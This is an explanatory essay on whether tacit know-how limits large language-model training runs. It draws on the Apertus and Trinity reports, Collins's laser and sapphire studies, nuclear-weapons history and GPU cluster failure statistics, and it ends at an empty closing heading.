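# Tacit know-how as the scarce input in large AI training runs

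## What a large training run requires and what open code supplies

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text using tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Building one begins with pretraining, in which a cluster of chips feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. The software for this is public and free, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Meta's TorchTitan. Yet attempts with good code and enough chips can still fail or produce models that disappoint their funders.

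One possible explanation is know-how, the practical ability to make a training run succeed, whether or not the people who have it can put it into words. Part of it may be tacit knowledge, which people learn through personal contact and which nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. If know-how is the scarce input that limits training runs, then a developer gains most from hiring experienced people, and export controls on chips or secrecy about code matter less than they seem to. The rival explanations are computing power, data and trade secrets.

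### From raw text to a launch plan

Two recent runs by newcomers show what the work involves. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre trained the larger of their two Apertus models, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of Trinity Large, a model from the start-up Arcee AI and two partner companies.

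A large training run first needs data. The Apertus team collected web text in 1,811 languages, dropped sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and filtered out toxic and personal material. Developers also choose a data mixture, which is the proportion of web text, code, mathematics and other sources in the training data. For Trinity, the partner company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rephrasing good web pages, and raised the share of code and mathematics as the run went on. Splitting text into tokens can also cause problems. During early runs, the Trinity engineers found that a splitting rule taken from earlier work needed minutes to process a single document if it contained a very long string of digits.

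Testing every idea at full size would take too much compute, so developers run ablations, small comparison runs that change one choice at a time. The Apertus team used models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Their standard design reached a loss (average prediction error) of 2.037. A new activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, lowered the loss to 1.997 on its own. A new optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, lowered it to 2.002 on its own. The team then combined the successful changes in a model twice the size, which matched the standard design's final loss with 30 to 40% fewer tokens.

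Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose rather than ones the model learns. The most delicate is the learning rate, which scales each parameter change. Training becomes unstable if it is too high, and the run wastes compute if it is too low. The best value changes with model size. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not have time to work out how it changes, or to try many values at scale, before they launched the large model.

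How many chips, and for how long? Developers estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, with the formula

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains the 6 in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. Working backwards from the error costs twice as much, because the chips must compute corrections both for each layer's weights and for its inputs. Two plus four is six. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

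Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind convert this number into training time in *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* (2025). One of Google's TPU v5p chips would need 435 years at peak speed. A pod of 8,960 would need 44 days if the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, which takes a good deal of work to achieve. The Apertus team counted about 6 million GPU-hours for its main run, which would fill 4,096 GPUs for 61 days, but estimated a realistic duration of about 90 days with overheads. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, N counts only the parameters in use. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens required about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth as many as Apertus.

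### What the framework does

A model of this size does not fit on one chip. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the memory needed for 70 billion parameters at 140 gigabytes, plus another 560 for the optimizer state, while a TPU v5p holds 96. A training framework is software that divides the job among many chips. It can give each chip a different share of the data and have each store only a slice of every layer's weights, fetching the rest just before use and discarding it afterwards. It can also split the arithmetic within a layer, place successive layers on different groups of chips, or divide long documents into sections for different chips to process.

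Each method has a drawback. In a pipeline, the later chips sit idle until the first data reaches them. Splitting the weights across chips works until the chips spend longer fetching weights than computing. In the 8,960-chip example, splitting the weights alone leaves each chip 468 tokens per step, when it needs about 850 to stay busy, so Austin and colleagues also split the work within each layer four ways.

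*TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user combine all of these from a configuration file. It also saves checkpoints (copies of the model and optimizer from which a run can restart) and logs the traffic between chips so that an engineer can find where a job has hung. On a model of 405 billion parameters and 512 GPUs, changing the pipeline schedule, the order in which groups of chips process batches of data, raised speed by 30%. The software includes both schedules, but the user has to know which one to choose. The published tests used at most 512 GPUs and measured speed at the 90th step, so they are good evidence of efficiency but almost none about how to keep a job running for three months. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* describes Google's open software for training across tens of thousands of chips.

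The user still has to supply the data and settings, find out why hardware malfunctions, and decide whether to stop a run that looks wrong.

### Keeping the run alive

Apertus ran on Megatron-LM, and its early speed on 2,048 GPUs varied widely. The engineers traced this to slow storage and to a bug in an Nvidia driver, which they worked around by turning off a feature. A fault in the Linux kernel also crashed machines until a patch fixed it. Trinity Large ran on 2,048 Nvidia B300s, which were so new that recurrent GPU errors eased only as updated firmware arrived. Its engineers also had to search through nightly builds of PyTorch, the library TorchTitan is built on, for one that ran well on the new chips. A better training framework would have prevented few of these problems, because they arose in the hardware and software around it.

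Once the chips are working, engineers watch the loss, which should fall quickly at first and then slowly. A sudden rise, called a loss spike, may pass, but a rise from which the run does not recover is called divergence. Trinity's first attempts were unstable in the component that assigns tokens to sub-networks. Its engineers devised a new balancing rule and made other changes, and the final run finished without a spike. Late in training, the Apertus team tried a less precise number format that made the run 26% faster. Training seemed normal for about 300 billion tokens, but then the loss jumped, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and the old format.

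Hardware faults also force restarts, and the Apertus engineers expected one every few hours. A restart loses any work done since the last save, but saving too often slows the run. The Young/Daly formula, the standard way to balance the two, sets the interval between saves at the square root of twice the product of the saving time and the average time between failures. The Apertus team chose to save every 250 steps. Such precautions increase effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that it keeps.

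The last stage is annealing, when developers lower the learning rate and often add their best data, which usually brings a visible gain. For the large Apertus model, which began annealing after nine-tenths of its training tokens, Hernández-Cano and colleagues saw no clear change in the slope of the loss and no large jump in test scores. Their main guess is that the peak learning rate had been too low from the start. If so, the run had a serious flaw despite being almost perfectly stable.

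### Rival accounts of the limit

Two newcomers finished such runs, which supports the view that open code and papers have removed the main barrier. The best-known statement of this view is a Google memo from April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and added that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Sernau was writing weeks after the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked. Volunteers were adapting the model for about $100 a time, and he described the new barrier to entry as "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop."

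Sernau's argument is about adapting models, and his memo says little about producing them. Nearly all of his examples start from a model that Meta had already trained. He calls retraining from scratch "the hard path" and gives one clear example of outsiders taking it, a set of models from the chip company Cerebras.

It still has defenders. The software consultancy Scott Logic argues in *The Rise of Open Weights* (2026) that it now "reads less like an opinion and more like a prediction", because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have kept close behind the leaders while releasing their models' parameters. But the same article notes that most of these developers do not disclose how they trained their models. DeepSeek's success shows that the leaders' advantage was smaller than investors had assumed, but not that public code was enough, because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund with a long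 history in machine learning and plenty of chips.

In an interview that Schneider and Hauser (2024) published as *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, the engineering podcast's hosts, Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, argued for the importance of skill. They discussed whether a state that had stolen GPT-4's parameters and read OpenAI's emails could keep up with OpenAI. Wang thought not, because training very large models rests on "hard-won expertise" in managing clusters, some of it specific to one data centre. Fanelli pointed to Mistral, whose team included some of the researchers who wrote Meta's LLaMA paper and built a model that was better for its size. His other example, Anthropic, weakens the argument. Its founders came from OpenAI but had not yet matched GPT-4, which suggests either that know-how is hard to transfer or that they lacked something else, such as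 chips. Neither speaker claimed to have run such a cluster. An unnamed source of Dwarkesh's, asked whether training fails in a handful of ways that a laboratory can fix permanently, expected new faults at every new scale, which would make any handbook go out of date as clusters grow.

On the third account, compute is the limit and the rest is secondary. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, came close to this view in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that many companies had fairly good models and that quality depended mostly on money raised and cluster size. Aschenbrenner limited this claim to the years when laboratories still published their methods. Skill might follow chips because, according to Fanelli, good people go where the hardware is. Compute can also substitute for experience, because a developer with spare chips can run more ablations and survive a failed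 run. Know-how can in turn reduce the compute needed, as the tokens saved by the Apertus recipe suggest. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far compute and know-how can replace each other, and whether there are mistakes that extra chips cannot make up for.

### Secrets are a separate matter

A laboratory may also lead because it keeps secret something that would fit on a page. One chapter of *Situational Awareness* argues that the leading laboratories guard such secrets badly. Aschenbrenner expected withheld algorithms to become worth 10 to 100 times more compute, and thought that many could be passed to a rival in a short conversation. Such secrets are the opposite of tacit knowledge, although the sociologist Harry Collins counts deliberate concealment among the reasons why knowledge goes unspoken. A peak learning rate, for example, can be written down, but it takes know-how to recognise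 from a flat stretch of loss, early enough to act, that the rate was wrong.

A single leak can expose a secret, whereas passing on know-how may take months of working side by side and may not be possible at all. Codification, the turning of know-how into documents, rules or software, helps only with what people can articulate. Engineers who change employers take both kinds of knowledge with them, so if a new lab improves after hiring from a leading one, the improvement shows that people matter but not which kind of knowledge they brought.

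### The same code in different hands

A direct test would give experienced and novice teams the same code, chips, data and deadline, then compare their models. It would need repetition because hardware fails at random. A run the size of Apertus takes about 6 million GPU-hours, so at an illustrative two dollars an hour, ten runs would cost $120 million. Each repetition would also need new novice teams, since a team gains experience from its first attempt. Companies will not run this experiment just to learn the answer. Their ordinary training runs can't replace it, because experienced teams tend to have more chips and their own modified code, and failed runs seldom get a technical report.

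Parts of the test are affordable. Hernández-Cano and colleagues replayed the exact training data of OLMo 2, an open American model, through their own Apertus recipe, matching model dimensions, batch size and learning-rate schedule. After 20,000 steps, their versions had reached OLMo 2's loss with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion. The recipe alone made a large difference, but it is now public, so the comparison measures only knowledge that people can write down, and only over the opening stretch of a run. However, settings that were stable for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model produced several loss spikes in the Apertus version, which the team would have treated with a lower learning rate.

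Statistical analysis is another substitute for a controlled experiment. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) fits the error of many models to their training compute and estimates how much of the remaining variation the developer's identity explains, but this estimate doesn't separate secrets from know-how. Failure records and logbooks show where people used their judgement during a run, but not what a less experienced team would have done. Newcomers who start from public code come closer to a controlled experiment, except that the people they hire may bring know-how with them. Researchers can give AI agents identical code and compute budgets, and can erase an agent's memory between attempts, which they can't do with a human team.

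## Lessons from lasers, sapphire and nuclear weapons

With older technologies, several groups have tried to build the same device from the same published papers. These attempts come close to an experiment nobody will pay to run in AI, in which expert and novice teams train the same large model side by side. The sociologists who studied the attempts took their main idea from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* retells Polanyi's example of a carpenter hammering a nail, who concentrates on the nail and has only a background awareness of the hammer, though that awareness guides the hand. Skilled people like this often can't explain what they are doing or why.

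Polanyi went further and argued that even a written message means something only to a reader who brings unwritten knowledge to it, so "the ideal of a strictly explicit knowledge is indeed self-contradictory." Even if he is right, his argument applies to cake recipes as much as to lasers, so it can't explain why some technologies spread easily and others don't. The important questions for a would-be laser builder or a new AI laboratory are how much unwritten knowledge the task needs beyond what any trained engineer already has, and how long that knowledge takes to acquire.

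### A laser that nobody built from papers

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. An electric discharge feeds energy into the gas, but near atmospheric pressure the discharge tended to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by firing very short pulses across the gas, and announced the laser in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

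In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He asked each for the names of others, and three further searches, including a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, found no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories where the technique had originated. Success was easy to judge because a laser either works or doesn't.

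Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. Those who did build a working laser had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or had sent someone to work there. Of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, four involved a longer stay, such as a fellowship or a student placement. Every laboratory that passed on the technique had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

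A visit was often not enough either, because the hosts did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One design needed electrodes with a particular curved profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shape roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins reckoned that the unlucky laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by cooperating with its neighbour. Experts could also overlook features that did matter. A visitor from Origin saw from experience that one laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy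 of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. One of the laser's developers told Collins of having four contradictory theories of how it worked.

Some of this was secrecy rather than tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. A member of Origin admitted that what scientists publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and several laboratories would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. An article could have described the banister rail in one sentence. When a much fuller article did appear, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, physicists at an American university set out to follow it. They began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call they changed the electrode material. So even detailed written instructions left doubts, though a phone call could settle them. Collins also conceded that a new field with visible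 apparatus was an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge. Two European laboratories had come within six months of Origin on the more advanced version, so capable groups could work out a good deal for themselves.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins watched some of the work himself in a later case, the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which expresses how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) reports that Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had for about 20 years claimed values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with so high a Q. But no laboratory outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figure.

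To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and uses a laser to track how the vibration fades. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the measured Q, so mistakes nearly always make the result worse, as they do in training a model.

In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to ask why, Checkhov checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. The group still trusted him because they had seen how he worked. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and in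 mid-June, after a 90-hour week in the laboratory, the group measured a Q above 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, which ruled out the suspicion that the Russians' success depended on special crystals. The equivalent for AI would be to show that a leading laboratory's results did not depend on better chips.

According to the leader of the Glasgow group, Checkhov mostly taught them patience. If several runs in a morning gave the same value, the group used to accept it as the crystal's Q, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. He also saved time on each run by halving the two and a half hours the group had spent pumping air out of the chamber. A rougher vacuum was good enough for learning, and he kept the best vacuum for the final measurement. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, and used fine Chinese silk instead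 of the group's steel piano wire.

Braginsky and his co-authors had mentioned in a book that a film of grease, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but they could not describe the right amount. The thread stuck and slipped if there was too little grease, and the crystal wobbled if there was too much. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied the ear method and found by trial that only some of them had suitable skin, so their notebooks distinguish Fred-greased from George-greased thread.

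Collins attributes only some of the 20-year delay to missing tacit knowledge. The Cold War had kept Russian and Western scientists apart, and doubts about the result gave Western groups less reason to persist. In July 1999, a few weeks after the Glasgow success, an Australian group briefly reported its own replication with tungsten wire, so a visit from Moscow may not have been the only way to learn the technique.

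### Collins's five classes

Collins divides tacit knowledge by the reason why it goes unspoken.

| Class | Why it goes unspoken | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert holds back a trick, or a journal has no room for it | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner attend to different variables, so one doesn't mention a point and the other doesn't ask | The short thread on which Checkhov hung the crystal |
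| Ostensive | Words and pictures can't convey it, but showing or touching can | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising that it matters | Details of thread and clamp that became significant only as the two groups worked together |
| Uncognizable | People have an ability without knowing how they exercise it, and others learn it by unconscious imitation | Forming acceptable sentences in one's native language |

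The boundaries between these classes are loose. Collins puts the choice of thread under three of them. He found no clear case of the fifth in the sapphire work, because both groups had the same general training. He leaves open whether some abilities can never be explained or whether science will one day explain them all. A laboratory short of time doesn't need to settle this, because it is held back by whatever nobody can explain to it today.

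Collins describes four ways in which difficult procedures become routine. Contact between people brings out what one side had concealed, overlooked or been able only to show. Better science helps people recognise knowledge they didn't know they had, which they can then write down. Skills that remain tacit can also spread from person to person, as a language does, until most of a field has them. Finally, someone may build a "turnkey" device that does the skilled part itself, as training frameworks do, at least for dividing a model among chips. If a skill spreads from person to person, it stops being scarce without anyone having written it down, so a shortage of good manuals doesn't prove a shortage of competent people.

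### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

A laser is a small device, whereas a frontier training run is a large organised project whose closest historical parallel in size is nuclear weapons. The Edinburgh researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's reasoning to nuclear weapons in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, and summarised their argument for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). They argue that widely stored documents survive almost anything, but skills decay without practice and die with the people who hold them. After a break of perhaps two generations, a country would have to reinvent the weapons even if it still had the old drawings, and in that sense the world could uninvent them.

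Part of their evidence is that able physicists badly underestimated the work. An early plan for Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

The Soviet team started with Stalin's full support and a detailed description of the American bomb, supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, had to explain why he needed so many, and ended up needing many times that number. Britain had documents and also more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped compile a manual from memory when they returned. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment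 assumed fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000, and the intended copy had turned into a different design. The British scientists had not seen every part of the work at Los Alamos, and they knew more about what the finished product should be like than about how to make it.

These histories do not isolate the effect of know-how. Every country also had to produce its own nuclear material, which took longer and cost far more than the design work, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can say how fast the teams would have gone if they had already had the material. They also concede that every overseas programme they examined seems to have succeeded at its first test. Three of the four countries that later developed the hydrogen bomb moved on to it faster than the United States had. The design on paper was never the main obstacle. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic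 Bomb*, in Nautilus, describes an experiment in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no background in the subject to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, but not to build it.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is the closest case to a newcomer with open code and plenty of chips. It bought much of the specialised equipment and software it needed and had a thorough collection of published research. After about 15 years it had no weapon, and international inspectors who examined the programme in 1991 found that its greatest weakness was a lack of skilled people. But it also faced other obstacles, because an Israeli air raid had destroyed its reactor and foreign governments had blocked some of its purchases.

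MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves give reasons for caution. Everybody now knows that the weapons are possible, so a new team has reason to persist where the first one might have given up. Related industries keep some of the skills alive, and a cruder programme might need fewer of them. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, makes a more basic objection: many specialties share the knowledge, and it changes with their work instead of vanishing. After the United States stopped testing, the laboratories received new experimental facilities and supercomputers, which helped them recruit and train another generation, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* This gives Sims some support, but the managers who ran the work said that the reliability of the weapons still rested on expert judgement, so the laboratories still depended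 on people even though the skills had changed. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with its materials, institutions and the meaning that people attach to it.

On this view, a training team resembles a weapons laboratory more than a lone craftsman, because its know-how is divided among data specialists, hardware engineers and the people who choose the learning rate. A new company that hires one celebrated researcher may therefore get as incomplete a picture as Britain got from its returning scientists.

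### Too costly to write down

Economists have questioned whether most of this knowledge is tacit at all. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, argue that people could write down much of what others call tacit, but don't because doing so would cost more than it would bring in. They complain that the term has become so vague that it "now obscures more than it clarifies." If they are right, the amount of tacit knowledge in a field depends on incentives, and it should shrink when the result is worth enough money.

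In the laser and sapphire cases, some of the tacit know-how could easily have been written down. One laboratory could have told another about banister rail in a letter. Collins proposes that experimenters add a few lines to their papers on how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now, so that others know how long to persevere. Scientists leave this out by convention, because admitting difficulty looks like weakness, and not because including it would be expensive or impossible.

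In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (2002), Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall reply that the economists confuse knowledge about the world with skill in doing something. A full description of a skill does not give the reader the skill. They add that most useful knowledge mixes written and unwritten parts, and that writing more of it down is not always an improvement. Kimble reports another objection, from the scholar Paul Duguid, that a manual needs a reader who knows how to interpret it. If that takes a second manual, the second needs a third, and the series can end only with someone who knows what to do without one.

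The nuclear laboratories offer a rough test of the dispute, because they had both the money and the motive to make their knowledge explicit. They wrote design programs of up to a million lines. Yet the weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs could not replace human judgement. The designers had an interest in saying so, because if only testing can train that judgement, there is a reason to oppose a test ban. But neither the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have wanted to defend the programs, denied the role of judgement. Incentives therefore seem to explain a good part of what goes unwritten, but some know-how stays unwritten even with a very large budget.

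The economists' argument implies that a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run has strong reason to write down what its engineers know. But it has very little reason to show what they write to anyone else, although some organisations do publish training handbooks. The knowledge can therefore be fully codified inside the company but look tacit from outside, in which case Collins would call it concealed.

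### How far the comparison with training runs holds

A physicist who copies a laser has to rebuild it from different metal, whereas software can be copied exactly. A training team can hand over its code, settings, checkpoints, data order and the loss at every step. This should reduce the amount of unrecognised knowledge, because settings are copied with the configuration file whether or not anyone knows they matter. If the Glasgow group had received such a file from Moscow for the sapphire experiment, it would have included the use of grease.

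Hardware is harder to copy than software. A team running identical software on another cluster may encounter none of the faults that delayed the Apertus and Trinity engineers, or it may encounter different ones. The group whose exact copy of a laser would not run had a similar problem.

Complete records also do little to fix mismatched salience. A log can hold thousands of measurements for every step, and a newcomer doesn't know which of them an experienced engineer would look at, or which alarming ones to ignore. The record of a successful run doesn't show what its team would have done if things had gone wrong. The electrode story suggests that published recipes probably also include some requirements as needless as those fine tolerances, which later teams copy because a famous model used them. A team can find out whether such a requirement matters only by doing a run without it.

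The Glasgow group could try 20 ways of hanging a crystal in three weeks, but one training run the size of Apertus takes months and costs millions of dollars. A developer can't repeat full-size runs as patiently as Checkhov repeated his measurements, but can imitate his other habit of learning on rough, quick measurements and saving the best vacuum for the end. Small ablations serve as the quick measurements. A newcomer can gain much of the missing experience from them with a modest amount of compute, provided that the results hold at full size. When they don't, people who have been through large runs know something that can't be learned from small ones.

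A failed training run is also harder to recognize than a failed laser. A laser that fails gives no beam, but a badly trained model still produces fluent text. Its developers may mistake a mediocre loss for the best their design can achieve, as the Glasgow physicists once mistook a repeated reading for the crystal's true Q. Developers can learn from rivals' published scores that better results are possible, as the physicists did from the Russian result, but not what to change.

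The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons for about three years from 1958, and the American laboratories relied more on their computer programs. People who had been there told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff, especially the younger ones, came to believe the calculations once some of the senior designers had left. When testing resumed, a trial showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons, and confidence in the programs fell. A developer that plans a large training run by extrapolating from small ones is in a similar but milder position, because each large run does test the forecast. An established laboratory may be able to judge its forecasts against several earlier large runs, while a newcomer has to trust its first forecast without that record.

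## Failure statistics from large computing clusters

Established laboratories also have records of how their hardware fails, and several companies have published theirs. These records help show which parts of running a cluster engineers have automated with software and which still need someone who has seen the problem before.

### Why one fault stops the whole run

Most large runs are synchronous. Each chip processes its share of a batch and then exchanges corrections with the others. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete. When one chip fails, the rest wait until the operators replace the faulty machine and restart every chip from the last checkpoint.

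Suppose that each of N servers fails r times a day on average, and that the failures are independent. The job then fails N × r times a day, and the mean time between failures, in days, is

M = 1 / (N × r)

Doubling the number of servers halves the average time between failures. According to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that moves data between chips, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably lose its first network link in less than half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

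Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, checked the formula against 11 months of records covering 4 million jobs on two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs in total. Automatic health checks examined each server every five minutes, and the researchers attributed a job's failure to hardware if a check had raised an alarm in the job's last ten minutes or in the five minutes after it. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. If the time between failures had fallen in strict proportion to the number of GPUs, the 1,024-GPU jobs would have averaged 8.9 hours. For jobs on 16,384 GPUs, the researchers projected 1.8 hours.

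The formula is more dependable than the failure rate put into it. The two clusters followed the same design, but the first had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the second had 2.3, perhaps because the second cluster's users ran less demanding jobs. The first cluster's rate also varied by a factor of seven over the year, as a driver bug, file storage problems and a few servers with bad network links each became the main cause of failures for a time. A newcomer who plans a run using another operator's failure rate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

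### Records from 2024 to 2026

Later papers repeatedly cite the failure record from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in 2024. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that hardware caused 78% of them, but that effective training time stayed above 90%.

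ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has described two generations of its training system. *MegaScale* (2024) covers a run that lasted several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs and restarted over 100 times. Software found and fixed more than 90% of the faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, ByteRobust, which reached 97% effective training time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. That run had 175 incidents, including 20 deliberate restarts to change the code or data. A one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model on the same cluster had 125 incidents, more than twice as many per day. Wan and colleagues explain that such models need many custom optimizations, whereas other developers had already tuned the standard design.

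The most recent large record is in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Meta's recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and an effective training time of 95 to 97%. *From Detection to Recovery* covers a much smaller cluster of 504 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, and lists 17 failures in 55 days.

Dividing the published counts by servers and days, with eight GPUs to a server, makes the records roughly comparable.

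| Run or cluster | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | Effective training time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta research clusters | 16,000 and 8,000 | 6.5 and 2.3 | Over 90% (estimate for large jobs on the bigger cluster) | Kokolis and colleagues |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.8 | Over 90% | *From Detection to Recovery*; *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | 1.4, without chosen restarts | Up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
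| Meta, recurring job | 32,000 | 2.3 | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| B200 cluster | 504 | 4.9 | Not given | *From Detection to Recovery* |

Each operator decided what to count, so small differences between their figures mean little. The drop in recovery time is clearer. The Llama 3 training run lost at most about 19 minutes per interruption, while Meta's newer job, on twice as many GPUs, lost at most five to eight.

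### How often to save

Part of that loss depends on how often the run saves a checkpoint. The Young–Daly formula for the best interval follows from a short calculation. Let δ be the time for which each save pauses training, τ the training time between saves and M the mean time between failures. The pauses take up a fraction δ/τ of the run. A failure can come at any moment between two saves, so on average it destroys τ/2 of work, and since this happens once every M, it costs a fraction τ/(2M). The total loss is

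L(τ) = δ/τ + τ/(2M)

To find the minimum, set the derivative, −δ/τ² + 1/(2M), to zero. This gives the Young–Daly interval:

τ = √(2δM)

At that interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2δ/M). This approximation works when τ is much shorter than M.

For Llama 3, the mean time between failures, M, was 186 minutes. If each save pauses training for one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes, and the run loses 10% of its time before counting restarts. With ten-second saves, the best interval drops to just under 8 minutes and the loss to 4%. Ten-minute restarts would add another 5% in either case. One-minute saves would therefore have been too slow to reach the effective training time that Meta reported.

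Engineers have since nearly eliminated the pause. MegaScale's chips copied their state to the server's ordinary memory within several seconds, then resumed training while a background process moved the copy to storage. In ByteDance's tests, Megatron-LM's standard save stopped training for 7 to 13 seconds, and ByteRobust's for less than 0.05 seconds. With a pause of 0.02 seconds and Llama 3's failure rate, the best interval between saves is 21 seconds, roughly one training step. ByteRobust can save after every step, so its users don't need to choose an interval.

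The remaining time lost to failures is spent restarting. At Meta, setting up connections among the chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000, where a full restart took up to ten minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. With ten-minute restarts, that would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. To reduce this loss, they divide the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 soon continue without it, and it later copies their current state and rejoins. They calculate that this would raise effective training time to 80%.

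Those percentages depend heavily on the 18 minutes between failures. The rate that Salpekar and colleagues measured on 32,000 GPUs implies a failure about every 50 minutes on 100,000. At that rate, ordinary restarts would leave 80% of the time for training and the new method about 93%. Either failures increase faster than the number of chips, or the cluster that failed every 18 minutes was less reliable.

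The team could run only one short test at full size, and it revealed two unexpected delays of 45 seconds each. One came from a feature that smooths the cluster's power consumption, and the other from a bug. The engineers had found other problems before the GPUs were available. For example, they simulated a run of that size on ordinary processors and found that one coordination step would take 9 seconds. They cut it to 0.7 seconds, and they later measured the same time on the real cluster. A team can therefore find some, but not all, of the problems of a 100,000-GPU run without having the GPUs.

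### Faults that give no error message

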